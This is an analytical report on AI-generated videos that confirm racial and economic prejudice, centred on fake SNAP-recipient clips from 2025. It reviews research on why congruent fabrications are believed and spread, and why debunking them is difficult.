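# Synthetic media that confirms prejudice: belief, spread and the limits of debunking

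## A false video about food stamps, and the terms needed to discuss it

Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo turn a short written prompt into a realistic clip. Some people use them to make clips in which members of a racial, religious or economic group behave as hostile viewers expect.

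The US federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, threatening the November payments of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 42 million people on low incomes buy food and which many Americans still call food stamps. PolitiFact reported that the Agriculture Department, which runs the programme, had told states to hold off on preparing the payments. Meanwhile, AI-generated videos about SNAP recipients spread. *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, from the health policy organisation KFF, describes several that gathered millions of views within days. Most showed Black women arguing with shop staff about their benefits, stealing from grocery stores, or boasting of living on public aid without a job. The Root's *Racist AI Videos of Black Women Complaining About Their EBT Cards* describes one, tagged as made with Google's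 Veo 3, whose caption invited viewers to make a video just like it. Platforms such as TikTok pay some creators according to the reactions they get, so videos that provoke outrage can earn money.

### The Atlanta interview

The best-known clip lasts 15 seconds. A reporter holding a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone stands on a sidewalk with a Black woman, who says she gets more than $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth of them for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. The reporter replies that this is the frustration people are voicing downtown.

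Neither the woman nor the reporter exists. In *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Duke (2025) traced the clip to a TikTok channel whose owner acknowledges that everything on it is AI-generated. The channel posted it on 28 October 2025. Duke could not find the reporter or the interview on the station's website, and a veteran of the station did not recognise the reporter.

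Whoever made the clip used Sora 2, which OpenAI had released only weeks before. The post had the hashtag #AI in its caption and an "AI-generated" tag, and Futurism's *Racist Influencers Using OpenAI's Sora* noted a visible Sora watermark. Other users then copied the clip to platforms where no disclaimer appeared. AfroTech reported nearly 500,000 views for one TikTok post, since deleted, and more than 1.7 million in all.

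The New York Times sorted more than 3,000 comments on the TikTok video, partly with AI tools, and found that nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if the interview had happened. The Star also ran the findings, under the title *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*. Hundreds of commenters vilified the woman as a criminal, some in openly racist terms, and others attacked government aid in general. On X, an influencer with more than 427,000 followers called it an "absolute SCAM".

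The two-thirds figure covers only commenters, and viewers who spot a fake may simply scroll on. The Times also could not tell whether inauthentic accounts had joined in. Still, some two thousand accounts treated the scene as real on the platform where its maker had marked it as AI. Even people who know they are watching AI video can make this mistake. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of comments inside Sora's own app, quotes users who had forgotten they were in the app and believed what they saw. A Sora clip from India appeared to show a man cooking biryani with water from a gutter. It had a watermark and its creator said it was AI, yet accounts on X and Facebook shared it as real, amid other AI videos denigrating Muslims.

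The amount the woman claimed might have made viewers doubt the clip. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Maximum Allotments* lists the most a household could receive when it appeared. In Georgia, as in the rest of the 48 contiguous states, the maximum was $994 a month for four people and $1,789 for eight, plus $218 for each further member. Eleven people could get at most $2,443, so the woman would have needed a household of at least twelve, on the full allotment, to receive more than $2,500. The average benefit was far lower, at $177 a month per recipient, according to Wilkins, in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*. The maximum for four people has since risen, but only to $1,023 from October 2026, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026).

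Duke did not make this comparison, but a colleague at the same site did for another video, in which a woman raged that her food stamps and housing benefits had fallen from $4,300 a month to $19. Miller (2025), in *Fact Check*, pointed out that SNAP paid a family of seven no more than $1,571. The woman was real, and she had said before that she posts such rants as satire.

### Fox News reports the clips as fact

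Fox News's website treated similar fake clips as real, though it did not use the Atlanta interview. On 31 October it published a story headlined "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown". TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints* quotes the story's original text, in which one woman insisted that feeding her children was the taxpayer's job and another asked how she was supposed to feed seven children by seven fathers. The story also cited a Fox contributor who had discussed a video on her YouTube channel and called it "insane". According to Blavity, social media users had been pointing out for days that such videos were fake.

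Fox then rewrote the story under the headline "AI videos of SNAP beneficiaries complaining about cuts go viral", removed the contributor's remarks, and added an editor's note admitting that the article had reported on apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that". Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* criticized Fox for turning one story into another under the same web address and timestamp instead of retracting the original. Fox later took the article down.

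The rewritten version seems to have introduced a new mistake by presenting the woman who talked about the taxpayer's responsibility as AI-generated. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* reported that she was a real person and that someone had edited her video to remove the context that she was joking. Wilkins also had to amend references to particular videos in the Futurism article about Fox's error. Fox's editor's note addressed only the origin of the footage. It did not explain that, without the footage, the story had no evidence that anyone had threatened to ransack a store.

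### The event claim and the group claim

A viewer can take two claims from a clip like the Atlanta interview. The *event claim* is that what the clip shows really happened, in this case that the woman sold her food stamps. The *group claim* is about the people she seems to represent, in this case that people on food stamps cheat.

The group claim is decades older than the video. In American political slang, a "welfare queen" is a woman, usually imagined as a Black single mother, who lives in luxury by cheating the public aid system. Ronald Reagan popularised the figure while running for president in 1976, with an embellished story about a Chicago woman who used 80 names and 12 Social Security cards (Turbay and Tang, 2026, *Arkansas campaign ad sparks conservative backlash*). The story drew on a real fraudster, Linda Taylor. Republicans spread the stereotype first, but both parties came to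 use it (The American Prospect, 2025).

All of Duke's evidence is about the event claim. The channel's admission and the missing station page establish that this interview never took place, but they are not evidence of how many recipients sell their benefits. Fact-checks usually stop there, because a fact-checker's job is normally to establish whether a particular video is authentic.

A true story would do just as little to settle the group claim. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested a social media personality on charges of fraudulently obtaining more than $4 million in SNAP benefits in Georgia, according to WGAU's *Trump administration's social media posts ahead of elections criticized for being inflammatory* (2026). Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins then posted a picture of a Black man holding what looked like a burning banknote, designed to look like the packaging of a "SNAP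 fraudster" Halloween costume. If a court convicted the person arrested, the event claim would be true, but the group claim would have gained only one example among some 42 million recipients.

Judging the group claim requires fraud rates. The crime described in the clip is trafficking. Its most common form, according to USDA's *Extent of SNAP Trafficking* (2021), is recipients selling benefits to food retailers for cash at a discount. The latest estimate of retailer trafficking is 1.6%, for 2015 to 2017, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025). States established fraud claims worth $68 million in fiscal 2023, or 0.06% of benefits. By another measure, from 2018 and cited by HuffPost, investigators had found fraud by a recipient in about 14 of every 10,000 participating households.

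These figures are incomplete. Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* describes fraud as relatively rare but cautions that nobody publishes a standard rate of trafficking by recipients, or an overall rate of recipient fraud. Established cases exclude fraud that the states fail to catch, and the retailer estimate is old and does not cover benefits sold to a neighbour. The true rate could therefore be some way above the official numbers, and cheating would still be far from typical. People who argue that cheating is typical sometimes cite a much larger number, the programme's payment error rate, which was 10.93% in fiscal 2024. That rate measures payments of the wrong amount or to ineligible households, and the Agriculture Department attributes most of them to unintentional mistakes by state agencies or recipients.

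The clips also mislead about who receives SNAP. Tuquero (2025) reports in *Who gets food stamps?* that white people were the largest racial group among recipients in 2023, at 35.4%, while African Americans made up 25.7%. Black people are about 13% of the US population, so they receive SNAP at a disproportionately high rate. Turbay and Tang attribute this to economic disparities produced by generations of structural racism. The higher rate reflects need and does not support the idea that Black recipients cheat.

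Some viewers separate the two claims on their own. Axios reported in *Racist AI fakes are now a business* that one person who shared a food-stamp video identified it as fake but still urged others to pass it on, because it justified their view of SNAP fraud. That person would have learned nothing new from a fact-check of the event.

### Definitions

A *deepfake* is synthetic media that appears to show a person saying or doing something that never happened. The Atlanta interview is a deepfake even though its speaker never existed. So is a video that Donald Trump posted of the Democratic politician Hakeem Jeffries in a fake moustache and sombrero, which the White House used again during the shutdown. An AI-generated kitten is synthetic media but not a deepfake. The rant that Miller checked is neither, because a real woman performed it.

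*Prejudice* is a negative attitude to people because of the group they belong to. A *stereotype* is a belief about what members of a group are typically like, and a person can know a stereotype without endorsing it. The reaction to a 2026 Arkansas campaign advertisement illustrates the difference. The advertisement promoted work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and portrayed a young white gamer named Brad as the idler. Several conservative commentators complained, and one argued that a Black woman would have been the accurate choice. Even people who found the complaint offensive had to know the welfare queen stereotype to understand it. Ange-Marie Hancock, who wrote a book on the subject, told Turbay and Tang that such tropes are "chronically accessible" in some voters' minds. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companion chatbots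 with an assigned race, notes that stereotypes also reinforce one group's power over another by limiting the stereotyped group's options.

*Congruent content* fits what a viewer already believes or feels, so whether a video is congruent depends partly on who is watching. The Atlanta clip is congruent for someone who thinks that recipients cheat, and also for someone who has no opinion about SNAP but dislikes Black people. It is incongruent for a recipient who struggles to feed a family on the average benefit. Makers of these videos can design them to match what viewers already believe. Tom Mould, a folklore scholar who has interviewed SNAP recipients, told HuffPost that so many of the clips take place in grocery stores because Americans watch strangers pay with benefit cards there and suspect fraud.

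A *correction* is any message that a claim is false. A *retraction* is a correction that comes from the original source or appears within the same report. Duke's article is a correction, and Fox's editor's note comes close to a retraction. An *AI label*, such as Sora's watermark or TikTok's tag, is a mark identifying an item as made with AI. It doesn't indicate whether the item's claim is true. A viewer can notice the label, accept it, and still think that the clip re-enacts something that really happens.

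### Two questions

People who hear a story that feeds their racial animosity will "latch on to it" and share it as proof, Mould said. Darjan Vujica, who worked in a State Department office that countered foreign influence operations, told the Times that "once disinformation is spread, it's hard to correct the record". Both beliefs about such videos are common and plausible. Research can test whether a fabrication spreads further because it fits a prejudice, and whether it resists correction for the same reason.

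The food-stamp videos alone cannot answer either question. Their 1.7 million views are a lot, but the figure means little without a comparison with equally well-made fakes that fit no stereotype. Nobody measured what Fox's readers believed before and after the rewrite. Viewers can also resist correction in two ways: they may still believe that the woman in Atlanta sold her food stamps, or they may accept that she never existed but remain just as sure that people on food stamps cheat.

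## Why a fabrication that fits a prejudice is easier to believe

Nearly two-thirds of the people who commented on the Atlanta interview took it for real. Some of them surely thought already that food stamp recipients cheat, and this belief probably made the clip more convincing. Researchers have two accounts of how that could work. In the Bayesian account, people treat the evidence alike but start from different beliefs. In the motivated reasoning account, people want one conclusion to be true, and this in itself makes them more likely to accept it. Someone who merely started with a mistaken idea of fraud rates should respond to good figures on fraud, whereas someone who wants the idea to be true has a reason to find fault with the figures.

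### Starting from different beliefs

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% is the same as odds of 1.5, and 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. In this form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

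The prior odds express how likely someone thought a claim was before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express how likely they should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief.

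In this example, which uses invented numbers, two viewers watch a food-stamp video like the Atlanta one without knowing that it is fake. Before watching, viewer A thinks the group claim "this fraud is common" is 60% likely to be true, and viewer B thinks it is 20% likely. Both think they would be twice as likely to come across such a video if the fraud were common than if it were not, so the video doubles the odds each gives to the claim. A's odds rise from 1.5 to 3, or from 60% to 75%, and B's rise from 0.25 to 0.5, or from 20% to 33%.

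A and B saw the same video, gave it the same weight and followed the rule exactly, yet A ends up fairly confident that the fraud is common while B still thinks it probably isn't. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to how much weight a person gave the video. Doubling the odds raises A's confidence by 15 percentage points and B's by 13, but it would raise the confidence of someone who was already 95% sure by only about two.

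A doubling overstates how much evidence the video provides. Even a genuine interview would show only one case among millions of recipients, so its likelihood ratio should be only slightly above 1. Once a viewer knows that anyone can produce such an interview by typing a prompt, the ratio is about 1.

The group claim also affects how believable the event claim is. Suppose both viewers think a video like this has a 55% chance of being genuine if the fraud is common and a 10% chance if it is rare. Viewer A, now at 75% on the group claim, should put the chance that the interview really happened at about 44% (0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 10%). For viewer B, the same calculation gives 25%. A should therefore find the interview nearly twice as believable as B does, even if A has no wish for it to be real and examines the footage just as carefully.

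A fabrication that fits existing beliefs can fool people even when no prejudice is involved. *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, describes its writer scrolling past a fake picture of Donald Trump using a walker and believing it. Credible reports of bruises on Trump's hand and of swollen ankles had made the picture seem plausible. But the writer also remembers thinking about the hypocrisy of Trump's remarks on Joe Biden's health, so perhaps the picture was agreeable to believe as well. It is hard even for the person who was fooled to tell which of these led to the belief.

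Following Bayes' rule also doesn't make a person's conclusions fair, because the rule puts no restriction on the starting belief. Someone who starts with a stereotype can apply the rule correctly and end up believing the stereotype more strongly. Viewer A's 60% could come from years of "welfare queen" stories, from other fabricated videos, or from dislike of the people who supposedly cheat.

### Wanting a conclusion to be true

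Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one prefers. In the arithmetic above, it is one more factor. Suppose viewer A resents public aid and would find it satisfying to learn that recipients cheat, and that this multiplies A's odds by a further 1.5. A's odds become 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5, a probability of about 82% instead of 75%.

The factor can also lower belief. If B would hate the same conclusion, and the dislike divides B's odds by 1.5, B ends at 25% instead of 33%. The gap between the two was 40 points before the video. Under Bayes' rule it would have grown to 42, but it is now 57.

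A researcher who surveys A only after the video, however, sees just the 82%. A might have started at 60% and been swayed by a motive as well as by the video. But A might equally have started at 69% and followed Bayes' rule, because 69% is odds of about 2.25 and doubling them gives 4.5, or 82%. Or A might have started at 60% with no motive and treated the video as stronger evidence than B did, with a likelihood ratio of 3, perhaps because A trusts the television station whose microphone is in the shot. Asking people what they believe both before and after the video would show whether A started at 60% or 69%, but not whether motive or trust explains the rise from 60%.

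Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning has this weakness. If Republicans believe a damaging story about a Democrat more than Democrats do, that fits both accounts. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, notes that Democrats and Republicans often start from different beliefs and may also differ in how informative they find each news channel's arguments. Both differences are consistent with Bayes' rule. Thaler designed an experiment in which neither could affect the result.

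### Thaler's experiment

Thaler's model concerns a person who receives a message, x, and has to judge whether it came from a true source, T, or a fake one, F:

logit P(T | x) = logit p + log [P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ [m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the equation is viewer A's calculation written as a sum. Here p is the person's prior probability that the source is true, and the middle term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The function m, which Thaler calls the motive, is how attractive the person finds each possibility, and φ, the susceptibility, is how much weight that attraction gets. When φ is zero, the last term is zero and the equation is Bayes' rule. Viewer A's factor of 1.5 corresponds to a last term of about 0.41, its natural logarithm.

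To isolate the last term, Thaler made the middle one zero by building each message around the reader's own guess. One question stated that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008 and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants had to give the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, and the payment rule rewarded them for doing so honestly. They then read that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which, and rated the chance that it was True News from 0/10 to 10/10.

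Someone who follows Bayes' rule can learn nothing about the source from a message that the answer is above or below her guess. She has said that both are equally likely, so she should think True News and Fake News each had an even chance of sending "greater". The likelihood ratio is 1, and her rating of the source should be the same whichever message she gets. Holding too tightly to her prior or underreacting to evidence in general would not change this, because those habits would affect both messages equally. If a Republican's rating goes up when the message suggests more murders under Obama, and a Democrat's when it suggests fewer, the main remaining explanation is motive.

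In June 2018 Thaler ran an experiment with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, of whom 987 passed the comprehension checks. On nine political topics, participants rated messages that suited their preferred party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics separately and was larger among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people overtrusted agreeable messages and undertrusted disagreeable ones. A repeat a year later with new participants gave the same result.

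One perverse consequence was that people trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. If a Republican had guessed too high a murder rate, True News would say the rate was lower than the guess and Fake News would say it was higher, which was the more welcome message. Half of the participants could also revise their guesses, and they followed agreeable messages more readily than disagreeable ones. Although the messages contained no information, they pushed people further apart on the political topics, where participants were more likely to move away from the average guess than towards it.

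Thaler considered several ways in which this effect could be an artefact. For instance, participants might have misunderstood what a median is and given a number they thought was too low. But the effect was much the same among participants whose guesses were exactly halfway between their own lower and upper bounds, who are unlikely to have made that mistake.

The bias is real but not large. The average rating was 57%, and a 9-point gap around that figure means the odds after an agreeable message were about 1.45 times the odds after a disagreeable one. Measured from neutral, that is a factor of about 1.2 in each direction, so the 1.5 in the example is on the high side. With 1.2, viewer A would end at 78% instead of 82%, only three points above the Bayesian answer. Nearly all of the remaining difference between A and B would come from their starting beliefs.

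Thaler's result is compatible with the view that motivated reasoning matters less than inattention. His experiment shows that the motive exists when there is no competing evidence, but not how much it matters when a viewer can also see a face, hear a voice and notice a Fox 5 microphone. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying participants for correct judgements of political headlines reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because they became more willing to accept true news that favoured the other party. The remaining 70% could reflect differences in prior beliefs, or motives that the payment was too small to overcome.

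Thaler's topics included discrimination against Black job applicants and crime by refugees, but he sorted people by the party they rated higher and did not measure how they felt about Black people or refugees. He found that people preferred their own party's version of the facts. It is reasonable to expect hostility toward a group to work the same way, since it also makes some conclusions more agreeable than others, but that is an extrapolation.

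### Whether video deceives more than text

Experiments have given surprisingly little support to the idea that, in Bayesian terms, footage such as the Atlanta clip should have a higher likelihood ratio than a headline. People still tend to think of video as stronger evidence than a written rumour.

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In the autumn of 2020, 5,724 respondents, representative of the United States, each scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. For some, the feed also contained an invented scandal about one of the candidates, Senator Elizabeth Warren. The researchers scripted remarks that she might plausibly have made near a live microphone and hired a professional impersonator to perform them. These respondents got the scandal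 as a deepfake video, as audio, as text, or as a skit that was openly an impersonation. Others saw a real attack advertisement, or nothing about Warren.

A deepfake video of a fabricated scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for audio and 42% for text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The differences were too small to be meaningful. Nieman Lab quotes an earlier draft with somewhat higher figures for the video and audio, in which 30% of those who saw a skit with an open impersonation also thought the scandal more likely real than not. The deepfake was therefore more convincing than the skit, but no more convincing than text in a newsfeed.

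Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant studies, of which only six compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. In two of the six, deepfakes created no more false memories than text did. In another two, viewers found deepfakes no more credible than text. In the last two, deepfakes scored higher on credibility and vividness. The design of one of these, *Effects of Disinformation Using Deepfake* (2021), may explain part of the difference. It compared a written message with the same message plus a deepfake, so people who saw the video were presented with the claim twice.

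For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Gillian Murphy and fellow psychologists in Ireland had a first-year undergraduate make political deepfakes with tools he could find online. The stories were invented scandals about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The 443 participants read, heard or watched one of them among true news items and said after each item whether they remembered the event. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of those who only read the story falsely remembered it, compared with 14% of those who heard or watched a deepfake. The figure was 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service.

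The researchers concluded that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text, although those numbers seem to favor video. The 443 participants were split across several formats and two stories, so each percentage is based on a modest number of people, and the effects on political attitudes differed between the two politicians. When the researchers finally asked which stories were false, more than three-quarters of participants picked the right one, but a third also picked a true story.

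Footage may help a lie because it seems to be direct evidence, but it may also hurt the lie by giving viewers something to inspect. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports five experiments, with 2,215 participants, in which people told real speeches from invented ones more accurately when they could hear and see the speaker than when they had only a transcript. They relied more on how the speaker talked than on what the speech contained. In the same experiments, deepfakes with the best synthetic voices were harder to detect than the same deepfakes voiced by a human actor.

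If that is right, the balance depends on the quality of the fake. Barari and colleagues made their videos in 2020, five years before Sora 2, and knowing how to spot a badly synchronised mouth is little help with a clip that doesn't have one. The Irish participants' 25% for the paid service is consistent with this. So the finding that video is no better than text probably understates what current generators can do, though none of these experiments can show by how much. Video may also affect viewers in ways that a question about belief does not capture. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment in which fake videos of scandals damaged reputations but text-only fakes did not.

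The information displayed around a video also affects how believable it seems. Ching and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jin and others varied the number of views shown under a deepfake and the number of followers of its channel. More views, which can look like endorsements, made the video seem more credible, and more followers made it seem more authentic.

For a stereotype, equality with text is already bad enough: the welfare queen became famous without any footage.

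### Party, opinion and prejudice

Most experiments on congruent fabrications have measured which party viewers support or what they think about a policy. Barari and colleagues also measured sexism, which is a prejudice in the sense used here. According to Nieman Lab's account of the draft, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the Warren scandal, and people who scored high on sexism were more likely to believe it than people who scored low. Within each of these groups, it made little difference whether the scandal came as video, audio or text.

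This is the best available evidence that prejudice makes a fabrication more believable, but it is indirect. The invented remarks embarrassed a particular politician and did not show a woman behaving as sexists expect women to behave. Sexism and party also overlap among American voters, so some of the difference between high and low scorers may be a difference between Republicans and Democrats. The draft attributes the pattern to motivated reasoning, but someone who already thought badly of Warren and reasoned by Bayes' rule would also find a scandal about her more probable.

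In a second experiment, the same respondents tried to tell which of eight news videos were authentic and which were deepfakes. Party made a large difference to their judgements of the authentic videos but hardly any to their judgements of the deepfakes. One authentic clip was a leaked recording of Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats believed it was real. Another showed Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it was real. People doubted real footage that embarrassed their own side or flattered the other more than they believed fake footage that flattered their own side or embarrassed the other.

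Part of this may reflect familiarity rather than bias. The authentic clips had all been in the news, and Republicans had probably seen more of the Obama recording than Democrats had. That would have made them more likely to expect it to be real, whereas a newly made deepfake was unfamiliar to everyone. Nieman Lab suggests that partisans may also have been answering a different question from the one asked. A Democrat may know that Trump gave that speech and still call the clip fake because it seems to misrepresent his months of playing down the virus. That would again confuse an event claim with a group claim, by taking "real" to mean "typical".

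Regardless of party, viewers' ability to spot a deepfake depended heavily on its content. Only 21% of respondents caught a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, whereas 89% caught one in which Trump announces his resignation before the election. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, concluded that the more controversial the depicted event, the less people believe it. A stereotyped clip avoids this disbelief among part of its audience. The Atlanta woman's $2,500 a month is outlandish to anyone who knows the benefit tables, but unremarkable to someone who assumes that recipients live well on public money.

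Shin and Lee (2022) gave 230 people news articles that took a side on abortion or marijuana legalisation, with either a deepfake or a real video. People who agreed with the article found the deepfake version as credible as the real one. Telling participants how cheaply anyone can make a deepfake reduced its credibility only among these people, which suggests that they believed it partly because they overestimated the evidence, not only because they were motivated to. The review by Ching and colleagues describes a similar result by Hameleers and others, who found that people rated both deepfakes and text more credible when the content matched their ideology. A lie's fit with people's views therefore seems to affect its credibility separately from the quality of the fake.

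Disliking the person in a video does not always make viewers more likely to believe a fake, and can make them suspicious of the footage. Ching and colleagues report an experiment by Ng in which people who considered a politician dangerous were less likely to think deepfakes of that politician were authentic, while people who found the politician trustworthy were more likely to.

The strongest claim that people more readily believe what fits their views comes from a study of headlines. *When politics trumps truth* (Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues, 2024) tested supporters and opponents of Trump early in 2020, with a first sample of 630 people and a second of 1,100 to confirm the results. Participants saw 16 headlines, eight about Trump and eight filler. Half of the Trump headlines flattered him and half did not, and each half included both real headlines and ones the researchers had invented.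 One invented headline was about him beating a chess grandmaster, and another was about him attending a private Halloween orgy dressed as the Pope.

Whether a headline suited a participant's view of Trump affected belief more than whether it was true. Dolan (2024), in *Troubling study shows "politics can trump truth" to a surprising degree*, gives the ratio of the two effects as 1.4 to 2.2. The researchers call this concordance-over-truth bias. It appeared at every level of education and on both political sides, with some sign that it was stronger among Trump's supporters. The best predictors were extreme views of Trump, one-sided media consumption and a conviction that one's own side is the objective one.

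People who did well on tests of analytic reasoning showed about as much of the bias as others did, which counts against the idea that people fall for such fabrications because they do not stop to think. The stronger reasoners were better at telling real headlines from fake ones chiefly when the accurate answer suited their politics. This does not prove motivated reasoning, because Trump's supporters and opponents began with very different ideas of what he was likely to do, and a Bayesian with either set of ideas would also rate the agreeable headlines higher.

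Earlier research had suggested the opposite. A 2021 review estimated that truth had more than four times the influence of political fit. Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* attributes the difference to method. Earlier researchers used existing headlines, often showed participants where the headlines had appeared, and told them what the experiment was about. Schwalbe and colleagues invented their false headlines, left out the sources and told participants the study was about memory and communication.

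That may also help explain a puzzle in the results of Barari and colleagues. Party affected whether people believed the fake Warren scandal when they came across it in a feed, but made little difference to how well they spotted deepfakes when asked to. People looking for manipulation look at lips and lighting, while people reading the news judge whether the story sounds right, and their prior beliefs and preferences affect that judgment. Scrolling through TikTok is much more like reading the news, so laboratory tests that announce their purpose may underestimate how much a fake benefits from fitting a stereotype.

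Schwalbe and colleagues did agree with Barari and colleagues on one point, that people resisted unwelcome true news more strongly than they accepted welcome false news. Fabricated videos are likely to increase this resistance, because they give everyone a respectable reason to dismiss real ones.

Something similar has happened in Sudan, where the army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. Supporters of the army spread a rumour that the RSF's leader, known as Hemedti, was dead, and dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports. Of the 378 people in it who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he had died, 47.4% disbelieved the video or were unsure of it.

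Mohamed's own research analysed comments on X and was not an experiment. One set of comments replied to a March 2024 post by Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, that shared a recording in which the army's commander seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated. Among 106 of the most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust, but only 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed identified for the distrust had to do with AI. The most common reasons, at 37%, concerned Gould's reputation and motives. In another 16.4%, the commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what they heard, one of them arguing that the buildings in question stood around military sites.

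Mohamed attributes this to motivated reasoning, and warns that people who reject a fake because it goes against their loyalties will have no defence against one that suits those loyalties. The warning is sound under either explanation. But we cannot tell from the comments which explanation is correct, since a reader with good reason to think Gould partisan should discount his posts. Mohamed also acknowledges that people who comment may be more political than people who only watch, and that X's algorithm partly determined who saw the posts.

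Mohamed coded commenters' political allegiance where they revealed it but did not measure prejudice, although it appears in the comments. One commenter, quoted as an example of distrust, accused Gould and his "fellow Jewish media friends" of supporting the RSF's crimes. The recording was a fabrication, but this commenter rejected it for an antisemitic reason.

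## Whether such content spreads further

People can share a fabrication without believing it. Some share a clip to mock it or warn others, and one person who shared a food-stamp video knew it was fake. So even if a stereotyped clip is easier to believe, it may not spread further.

A post's view count includes views from both recommendations and sharing. A platform's recommendation system shows a new post to some users, then uses their reactions, such as watching to the end, pressing "like" or commenting, to choose who sees it next. Far fewer people share the post with their own friends or followers. The maker may earn money from the views and so have a reason to make another clip.

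Finishing a video on TikTok is enough to give the algorithm a reason to recommend more like it, according to Beatriz Lopes Buarque of the London School of Economics in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025). *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an investigation of TikTok and Instagram, covered search results instead of feeds because feeds depend so heavily on each user's past activity. Someone who lingers over clips of migrants behaving badly will therefore tend to see more of them, even without sharing any.

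A video can be viewed far more often than it is shared. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes a clip of an invented raid in which an immigration officer leads a Latino Walmart worker to a bus. The clip had 4 million views, 16,600 likes, 1,900 comments and 2,200 shares, or about one share for every 1,800 views. A share into a large group might bring in that many viewers, but Facebook's recommendations probably supplied most of the audience.

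### Why small differences in sharing compound

Suppose that each post of a clip leads, on average, to R further posts by people who saw it. Those posts lead to R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected number of posts in the whole chain is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R, the average number of new posts each post leads to, rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average chain doubles from 5 posts to 10. If every post reaches 1,000 people, that rise takes one more sharer per 10,000 viewers, 9 instead of 8.

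How far a clip spreads depends on its audience as well as its content. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that R is 0.9 when only people who resent migrants see the posts and 0.5 when only indifferent people do. If a feed shows every post to equal numbers of both, R is 0.7 and the average chain is 3.3 posts long. If it shows the posts only to resentful people, the average chain is 10 posts long, three times as long, although nobody has become more willing to share the clip.

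This simplified model assumes that every post reaches the same number of new people, whereas real audiences overlap and run out. It describes an average, although most real chains end at once and a few become enormous. When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the chain grows until it runs short of new viewers. The model also leaves out recommendations, which seem to have mattered more than shares for the Walmart clip. It shows that a slight preference for sharing congruent content could have a large effect, but whether people have such a preference has to be measured.

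### Measurements on X and in the Canadian election

The best-known older result, from before video generators, is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's 2018 finding that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter (now X).

The largest recent studies also use X, because the company publishes data from Community Notes, which lets users write explanatory notes on misleading posts. A note appears under the post only if raters with differing views find it helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts that received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. They had a language model read the notes to identify posts with AI-generated material, and it found 6,024 (7.3%).

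Those posts received 40% more impressions, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than other misleading posts. An impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen. Some of this advantage came from other differences, such as topic, tone and account size. After the researchers adjusted for these, the posts still received 12% more impressions, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes.

In the model above, a small change in behaviour is enough to produce 16% more reposts. With R at 0.8, a post leads to four reposts on average. If viewers were less than 3% more willing to share, R would rise to 0.82 and the average to about 4.6.

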